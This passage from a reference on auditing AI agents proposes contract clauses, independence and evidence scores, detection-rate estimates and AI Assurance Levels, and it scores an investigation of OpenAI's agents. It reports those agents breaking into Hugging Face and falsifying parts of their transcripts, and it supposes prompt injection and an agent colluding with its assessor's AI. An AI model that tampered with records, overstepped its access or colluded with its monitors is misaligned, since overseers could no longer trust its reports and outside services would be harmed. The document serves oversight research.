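Courts can force a company to hand over records that no contract would have covered. California sued OpenAI in the week of the company's announcement. The state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, said the attack on Hugging Face was one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". OpenAI may rebut these allegations. A plaintiff's lawyers can normally demand internal messages and question witnesses under oath, so the suit could produce evidence that none of the four assessors will see. But that evidence would arrive late and cover only the events in dispute.

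### Clauses for an assessor's contract

Until a law does more, customers have to get these protections by contract. METR's proposals of October 2026 include private interviews with staff, timely publication, and disclosure of any redactions and limits on access. This disclosure is perhaps the most valuable of these and burdens an operator the least.

The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, found a problem with the safeguards of OpenAI's GPT-5.5. OpenAI said it had repaired the problem, but the institute could not properly test the final version (Transformer, *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals*, 2026). Because the institute disclosed this, readers know they have only OpenAI's word that the repair worked. If it had not, many would have assumed that a government laboratory had approved the product.

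The hospital could ask for the following clauses before it relies on an assessment of Calder:

1. Appointment. The hospital chooses the assessor from a list of qualified firms. Calder may reject an individual only for a security reason that it states in writing.
2. Payment. Calder pays the whole fee in advance into an account that the hospital controls. The fee is the same whatever the verdict.
3. Other business. The assessor publishes all income, free services, shares and offers of purchase that it or its parent company has had from Calder in the past two years. It takes no other work from Calder until a year after the report.
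4. Scope. The contract lists the systems, dates and questions, and reserves a fifth of the time for unexpected leads. The report states any later change to the scope, who asked for it and why.
5. Access. The assessor draws its own samples and can repeat Calder's tests with changes. Calder meets each request within five working days or explains in writing why it will not.
6. Staff. The assessor may talk in private to any employee or contractor. Calder may correct a factual claim but may not ask who made it.
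7. Protection. Calder gives its staff a written list of what they may share and does not punish anyone for keeping to it. An outside lawyer reviews the dismissal of any employee who helped the assessor in the previous year.
8. Comments. Calder has ten working days to point out errors in the draft. The assessor decides what to change and publishes a list of the changes that affect a conclusion.
9. Redactions. Calder may remove only patient data, legally privileged material, security weaknesses that it has not yet repaired, and trade secrets of kinds that the contract defines. Every redaction is visible and carries a reason, and a neutral referee settles disputes.
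10. Publication. The assessor publishes by a fixed date and needs nobody's approval. If it cannot reach a verdict, it may announce that.
11. Ending. Calder may suspend access immediately after a security breach. The assessor may then publish the fact of the suspension and whatever it has found so far.
12. Limits. The assessor may always state what it asked for and did not receive, what it could not examine, and which conclusions depend on those gaps. No confidentiality clause overrides this right.

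## Rating and reporting the dependence that remains

Calder will probably refuse some of these clauses, and the hospital may accept weaker ones because the alternative is no assessment. The assessor will then depend on Calder in some ways, and readers can allow for that only if the report lists them. Public documents about AI agents rarely disclose such dependence. *When Agents Act Unwatched* examined 63 research papers, technical documents and governance documents. Of these, 37 clearly showed what records a system keeps of an agent's actions, but only four clearly showed whether the party checking the agent's work was independent of the agent. The sample favoured documents with more technical detail, so typical documents may disclose even less, though companies may have arrangements they don't publish.

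The word "independent" doesn't help much without a stated degree of independence. Ghanem and Al-Bander note that a UK government toolkit of September 2026 recommends testing by people "independent from the AI project team" but doesn't specify how independent they must be. A department could follow this advice and lower its own risk score even if the testers used the same AI model as the system and read logs that the system's operator could rewrite.

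### Three scores from 0 to 3

Ghanem and Al-Bander propose publishing three scores with every audit of an AI agent. The scores rate who controls the assessor, how many AI components the assessor shares with the audited system, and how hard the evidence is to falsify.

| Score | Control of the assessor | Shared AI components | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The agent or its operators review their own work | Same model, instructions, safety filters, tools and hosting | The agent's own account |
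| 1 | A second team in the same organisation, under the same managers | A different version of the model, with tools, filters or hosting in common | Ordinary logs that the provider controls |
| 2 | A separate organisation that the operator hires and pays | A different vendor's model and different tools; at most the same cloud company | Signed records in a tamper-evident log with an outside witness |
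| 3 | A third party, such as a regulator, appoints and pays the assessor, who has an enforceable right of access | No AI components in common, fixed checks that anyone can repeat without the operator, and a separate route to the data | Signed and witnessed records that attested software produced |

The audit's grade is the lowest of the three scores. The evidence score is the lowest score of any record the verdict depends on, so a single unsigned log can reduce it to 1. If either side keeps its models and tools secret, the score for shared components cannot exceed 1.

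Calder's original statement would get 1 for control if its safety team is separate from the engineers but has the same managers. It would get 0 for evidence, because the analysts worked from summaries the agents had written.

An operator that assigns its own scores is again grading its own work. The company that fingerprinted web pages gave itself 2 for control and 2 for evidence. Ghanem and Al-Bander report this as an example of how to use the scale and do not endorse the result. An outsider can check such claims against contracts, payment records and the identifiers of the models in use.

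The scores don't measure the quality of the audit or the completeness of the records. An audit that scores 3 on everything could still miss Calder's deleted backup if the recorder was in the wrong place. Ghanem and Al-Bander therefore want the report to include both the scores and the share of important records that declare their scope. If anyone has measured how many faults the assessor detects, the report should also give the assessor's false alarm rate, because an assessor can detect every fault by flagging everything.

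### What the scores imply in a calculation

Ghanem and Al-Bander calculated what the scores would mean for the agent in their invoice example. They consider four faults:

- a hidden instruction in a supplier's note stops the agent from raising an alarm
- a duplicate invoice carries altered payment details
- the operator rewrites the log afterwards
- the agent secretly cooperates with the assessor's AI to suppress a finding

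For a fault the agent missed, they multiply the chance that the assessor catches it by the chance that the assessor then reports it. The result is zero if they consider the evidence too weak to reveal that kind of fault.

For an internal team that uses the same model family as the agent and reads the provider's logs, Ghanem and Al-Bander assume that 90% of the two models' misses have a shared cause. The second model therefore catches only 9.9% of what the first missed. They also assume that the team reports 60% of what it catches, so it reports 5.9% of what the first model missed. These figures apply to the first two faults. They assume that ordinary logs cannot reveal the other two, so the team finds none of them.

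The assumed reporting rate is 90% for an outside firm paid by the operator and 100% for an assessor appointed by a regulator. The assumed catch rate rises to 50.9% with another vendor's model and to 85.9% at the top level. The table gives the chance that the audit finds and reports each fault, and lists the scores in the order control, shared components, evidence.

| Audit | Scores | Hidden instruction | Altered invoice | Rewritten log | Secret cooperation |
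|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal team, same model family, provider's logs | 1, 0, 1 | 5.9% | 5.9% | 0% | 0% |
| Outside firm, same model family, witnessed logs | 2, 0, 2 | 8.9% | 8.9% | 90.0% | 8.9% |
| Outside firm, another vendor's model, witnessed logs | 2, 2, 2 | 45.8% | 45.8% | 90.0% | 45.8% |
| Internal team, no shared AI, attested records | 1, 3, 3 | 51.6% | 60.0% | 60.0% | 51.6% |
| Outside firm, no shared AI, attested records | 2, 3, 3 | 77.3% | 90.0% | 90.0% | 77.3% |
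| Regulator's appointee, no shared AI, provider's logs | 3, 3, 1 | 85.9% | 100% | 0% | 0% |

On these assumptions, an outside firm that uses the operator's model family does much worse on three of the four faults than an internal team that shares no AI with the agent. Before the hospital relies on an outside firm, it should ask which model the firm uses.

These percentages are not measurements, and Ghanem and Al-Bander warn against quoting them as expected detection rates for a real system. Taiko Toeda of MOBIUS, a company in Tokyo, reproduced the study from its published code. This is good evidence that the arithmetic is right, but it does not test the assumptions.

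### What changes with the assumptions

The internal team's 5.9% depends on two guesses. If 95% of the misses have a shared cause and the team reports only 40% of what it catches, the figure falls to 2.0%. If both percentages are 80%, the figure rises to 15.7%. The calculation covers only what the second AI model contributes, so a team whose staff test the system themselves could do better.

The outside firm's minimum of 77.3% depends on how much the top level for shared components improves on level 2. If the firm catches hidden instructions and secret cooperation no more often than it would with a single model from another vendor, its minimum drops to 45.8%.

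The zeros follow from the all-or-nothing assumption about evidence, whatever the other numbers are. That assumption seems too strict, because an operator who rewrites a log carelessly may leave contradictions in it, and a customer's records may expose the change. The chance of discovery is probably low rather than zero.

The worst-case result depends on which faults are included. Ghanem and Al-Bander also tried adding a fifth fault, in which somebody invents records before they reach the log. In their calculation, only attested records can reveal this fault, so adding it means that every audit with an evidence score of 2 or less finds nothing in its worst case.

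Evidence from other fields suggests that the assumed reporting rates may be too generous. In Gujarat, auditors hired and paid by the plants they inspected passed at least 65% of the readings that were actually over the limit. Those auditors would score 2 for control, a level at which Ghanem and Al-Bander assume 90% reporting. With a reporting rate of 35%, the outside firm's 77.3% would fall to about 30%. Pollution auditors in one Indian state may be a poor guide to AI assessors, and some of them probably never took the measurements, so the problem was not only in reporting. Even so, the 35% rate is based on an experiment, while the 90% rate is a guess.

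### Why the lowest score is not enough

Ghanem and Al-Bander use the lowest score because an operator needs only one weakness to get an undeserved favourable report. An assessor under the operator's control may approve anything, however good the logs are, and an honest assessor can't find evidence that someone has removed. An audit that scores 3, 3 and 0 would average a respectable 2, even though its verdict depends on the agent's own account.

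One test compared three ways of turning an audit's scores into a grade, using all 64 possible combinations of scores. For each combination, it compared the rescaled grade with the audit's chance of finding and reporting the fault it handled worst. Averaging the scores made the audit look better than its worst case in 92% of combinations, compared with 27% for taking the lowest score and 16% for multiplying the scores. However, multiplying made audits look worse than they were more often than taking the lowest score did. Averaging is clearly a bad idea, but the case for the lowest score over the product is weaker. It rests partly on convenience, since readers can see from the lowest score which part of the audit to worry about.

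Grading audits by their lowest score can also rank two of them in the wrong order. In the table above, the internal team with no shared AI and attested records has a grade of 1 and finds at least 51.6% of each fault. The outside firm that scores 2 for everything has a grade of 2 but finds only 45.8% of three of the faults. In about 5% of all pairs with different grades, the audit with the lower grade had the better worst case, and in 24% the worst cases were equal. Audits with the same grade can differ even more. The regulator's appointee who reads the provider's logs also has a grade of 1, but has a worst case of zero.

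Nobody has matched the three scales to one another, so a 2 for control and a 2 for evidence may not give equal protection, even though both are the third of four levels. This is also a problem for fixed minimums. Ghanem and Al-Bander provisionally suggest minimums of 1, 1, 1 for low-risk systems, 2, 2, 2 for high-risk ones and 3, 2, 3 where safety is critical. In their calculation, an audit that just meets the safety-critical minimum has a worst case of 50.9%, while one that scores 2, 3, 2 would fail that minimum but has a worst case of 77.3%.

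An assessor should therefore publish all three scores, and a customer should set its own minimum for each based on what it fears. If the hospital mainly fears that Calder will rewrite the log, it should start with the evidence score. In the calculation, raising only the evidence score of a 1, 1, 1 audit to 2 lifts its worst case from zero to 17.4%, while raising the control score or the shared-components score to 3 leaves it at zero.

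### AI Assurance Levels

Brundage and colleagues proposed a different scale in January 2026. Their four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) describe how much confidence an audit of a leading AI developer can justify.

| Level | Typical work | What the auditor can conclude | What could still escape |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months on one system, mostly taking the company's statements at face value | Standard tests of this system revealed no glaring problem | Any deliberate concealment, and gaps between written policy and practice |
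| AAL-2, moderate | Several months or more, including interviews across departments and repeats of some of the company's own tests | The company's results are repeatable, and it followed its procedures where the auditor looked | Problems in areas outside the sample, secret training runs and sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3, high | Several years, with every system and decision open to examination | The company has trained no undisclosed model above an agreed size | Very skilled deception, such as tampering with the monitoring itself |
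| AAL-4, very high | Continuous checks, including hardware tests and unannounced inspections | The company is keeping to agreed restrictions, even if it is trying to cheat | Methods of evasion that nobody has thought of |

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for all frontier AI, which they define as general-purpose systems no more than a year behind the best. They recommend AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. They expected AAL-2 to become practical by mid-2026 and thought that, with heavy investment, AAL-3 might follow in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027. They roughly estimate that an audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000 at AAL-1, $1 million or more at AAL-2, and several million dollars a year at higher levels.

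The difference between AAL-1 and AAL-2 matters most to a reader of a favourable report. An AAL-2 auditor repeats some of the tests and draws conclusions mainly from direct evidence, so the auditor can notice that a company published only its best results. At AAL-1, a company that selects its evidence carefully could escape notice.

The two scales measure different things. An AAL reflects the time, access and effort that go into an audit, as well as the auditor's independence. A regulator's appointee who spent one afternoon on excellent evidence could score 3 for everything on the Ghanem and Al-Bander scale without reaching AAL-1. But the descriptions of the first three AALs don't cover which AI model the auditor uses to analyse the evidence, so an AAL-2 audit could still share the developer's blind spots. A report should give both ratings where both apply. Calder only runs agents and doesn't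 develop leading models, so the AALs fit it loosely.

Brundage and colleagues also want audit conclusions to expire when the conditions they rest on change. A verdict on one version of a model can become misleading within days if the company replaces the model or its safeguards.

### Scoring the investigation at OpenAI

METR and Redwood Research's investigation of OpenAI's agents shows how the scores apply to a real case. The scores here are this reference's interpretation of the published facts, not scores assigned by METR or by Ghanem and Al-Bander.

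The investigation scores 2 for control. METR is a separate organisation and took no fee, which is better than level 2 requires. But OpenAI invited the investigators and could have withdrawn their access, so the investigation does not reach level 3. The score leaves out much of what critics objected to. Fortune (2026), for instance, asked why the investigators got only six days on site. The score would still be 2 if OpenAI had allowed six months and given up its right to redact.

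The score for shared components is 0 or 1, depending on the agent. It is 0 for the agents that ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, about 5% of those involved, because that model also did most of the analysis. The other 95% ran on an unreleased OpenAI model. METR says OpenAI redacted some details of that model's training, so those agents cannot score above 1. The investigation as a whole takes the lower score, 0. But Ghanem and Al-Bander treat a person who repeats a check as sharing no AI components with the system, so a finding that the investigators confirmed by reading the transcript themselves should score above 0. Scoring each finding separately would make more sense.

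The investigation gets 1 for evidence because OpenAI supplied ordinary logs from its own systems. Even that may be too high, since records at level 1 are supposed to be protected from the agent, and agents had falsified small parts of about 7% of the transcripts. Hugging Face's records also get 1 at most, because they were ordinary logs too. That may be too low, since OpenAI did not control them and they strongly support the finding that its agents broke in. The scale has no level for an unsigned record that a victim kept.

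The scores are therefore 2, 0 and 1, and the grade is 0. An AI agent's report on itself would get the same grade, which is unfair to investigators who exposed tampering and disputed OpenAI's account of the agents' motive. The three separate scores are more useful because they show where improvement would be easiest. Analysing the same transcripts with another vendor's model and separate tools could have raised both the middle score and the grade to 1. For a middle score of 2, OpenAI would also have had to disclose the details it withheld about the main model.

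The AALs don't fit well either, since Brundage and colleagues designed them for audits of systems and companies, and this was a short investigation of one incident. AAL-1 is probably the closest. The investigators had some of the access typical of AAL-2, such as staff interviews and details of an incident, but they didn't have months to work or the chance to test the main model. They also relied on OpenAI's word for several facts, including that the transcripts were unredacted.

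Neither scale shows how much of the incident the investigation covered, so readers need its limits stated in words. For example, OpenAI reports that the agents also attacked one other outside service, which was beyond the investigators' scope.

### A model statement

A statement of independence and limits should be short and appear before the findings. METR put its statement about redactions on the title page. The example below, for the hospital's assessment of Calder, uses invented figures.

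> **Statement of independence and limits**
>
> The assessor read a random 300 of the 9,400 transcripts that Calder holds for October to December and found no harmful session. At most about 1% of the 9,400 are likely to contain one (95% confidence). The score for control of the assessor is 3. The hospital chose the assessor and paid the fee from money Calder had deposited in advance, and the contract gives the assessor a right of access. The score for shared AI components is 2. The assessor searched the other transcripts with a different vendor's model and its own tools. The score for evidence is 1. Calder kept the logs, and its administrators could have altered them before 2 January, when the assessor received a fingerprint of each transcript. The verdict does not cover the 600 sessions that have no transcript, 70 of which Calder cannot explain. It also does not cover deletions inside scripts,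 because Calder recorded 54 of the 60 events that the assessor planted and the other six were all such deletions. Calder refused interviews with its contractors and removed two descriptions of security weaknesses that it has not yet repaired. Neither the refusal nor the redactions affect the verdict. This statement lapses on 30 June, or earlier if Calder changes its agents' model, their permissions or its logging. The lead assessor, who had authority to withhold the verdict, assigned the scores and signed this statement.
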